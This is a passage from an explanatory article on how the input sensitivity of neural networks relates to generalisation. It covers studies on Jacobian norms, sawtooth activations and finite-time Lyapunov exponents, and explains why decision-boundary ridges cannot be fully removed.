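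Philipp trained 19 two-layer networks on each of six such datasets. The networks differed only in how fast their sawtooth activation function zigzagged, which sets the coefficient. Philipp again tuned the learning rate separately for each network. The best initial coefficient rose roughly in proportion to how tightly the examples were packed, and was as high as 10,000 for some datasets. Networks that began almost linear still did well at a weight of 0.9 but failed badly at 0.99 and above.

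This is the most controlled evidence in the two studies because sensitivity and data were varied separately. It shows that high sensitivity harms learning only when it exceeds what the task needs. Tasks with ordinary datasets, whose examples are spread fairly evenly, need little sensitivity.

### What training does to sensitivity

In Philipp and Carbonell's experiments, training lowered the coefficient of most architectures. Philipp found a rough threshold at an initial value of about 100,000. Below it, the final coefficient was usually much smaller than the initial one, and networks that started higher also ended higher. Above it, the coefficient barely changed. These networks could still reach zero training error but did no better than guessing on new examples.

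One plausible reason is the tiny learning rate such networks need. Their weights hardly move, so the function changes just enough to fit the training examples and stays almost as erratic as it was at initialisation. The figures for trained networks cover a selected group, because Philipp left out every architecture that never beat guessing.

Sensitivity also varies across the input space. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured the Jacobian of the class probabilities that a trained network assigns to an image. In one test, they used a network that classified all its MNIST training digits correctly and moved the input around an ellipse through three of those digits. The size of the Jacobian dropped sharply near each digit but stayed uniform along random ellipses far from any data. The network was more sensitive between digits of different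 classes than between digits of the same class.

They then compared thousands of fully connected networks, up to 65 layers deep, on four image datasets. Nearly all fitted their training data perfectly. Networks with larger Jacobians at the test images had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. A second measure, the number of times units switched between linear pieces along a path, did not reliably predict the gap because it depends heavily on network size.

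Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed in a single choice:

- correct or random labels;
- with or without data augmentation;
- ReLU or a saturating activation function;
- small batches or the whole dataset at each step.

In each comparison, the choice that improved generalisation also lowered the Jacobian norm. The experiments show that each choice causes both changes, but not that lower sensitivity improves generalisation. Random labels, for instance, force a network to separate similar images arbitrarily, which raises its sensitivity, but they also leave no pattern that could generalise to new images.

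The Jacobian of the class probabilities also depends on how confident the network is. For two classes, the derivative of a probability p equals p(1 − p) times the derivative of the score behind it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a network can shrink this Jacobian 25-fold just by becoming more confident, even if its scores respond to the input as strongly as before. The images with the largest Jacobians were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had Jacobians many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones, because the network was confident in its wrong answers.

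When networks fit ten equally common classes with near certainty, their outputs have a total variance of about 0.9, so the Jacobian ranks networks on the same data in roughly the same order as S_l would.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the comparison to convolutional networks and reports that sensitivity to random perturbations predicts test loss even before training. Dropout and batch normalisation reduced both sensitivity and test loss. The batch normalisation result does not contradict the explosion it causes, because that explosion occurs in very deep untrained networks without skip connections. These findings are also correlations, but sensitivity plausibly affects test loss directly. A network that reacts strongly to accidental details will give different answers when trained on a different sample of data, and this variation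 adds to its test error.

### Ridges between the classes

A good classifier should be sensitive at the boundaries between classes, where its answer must change, and insensitive elsewhere. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023) trained fully connected networks of several widths and depths to sort points in a plane into two classes, and measured sensitivity at every point by the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent. In narrow networks, the large exponents formed ridges along the decision boundary. With images of handwritten digits, similar structures in the input space accounted for variations in the network's accuracy and in how uncertain its predictions were.

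Suppose the output of a ten-layer network rises from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.1. The derivative there is about 20, so the exponent is ln(20)/10, or 0.30. If the derivative is 0.01 elsewhere, the exponent there is −0.46. Few inputs lie in the steep region, so it would barely affect an average over the data. A trained network can therefore have a few places with extreme sensitivity that a single S_l doesn't reflect, and an adversary would look for those places.

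*Dynamics to decision* (2026) develops a mathematical theory connecting decision boundaries to the full spectrum of exponents, one for each direction in which the layers stretch an input. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) tracks random noise through the trained layers of language models.

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) added a penalty on large Lyapunov exponents to the training error, and the resulting networks withstood adversarial perturbations better. A neural ODE replaces the sequence of layers with a differential equation that moves the input continuously, much like a residual network with infinitely many tiny blocks. Because the experiment manipulated sensitivity, the result is causal evidence, but only for small problems with two inputs.

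Such a penalty cannot remove the ridges altogether. If two inputs of different classes lie 0.5 apart and the network must output −1 for one and 1 for the other, its derivative has to reach at least 4 somewhere between them. In a ten-layer network, the largest exponent at that point is at least 0.14, whatever the training method. A penalty can widen a ridge until it fills the space between the classes, but if it lowers the exponents further, the network can no longer give both inputs the right output.
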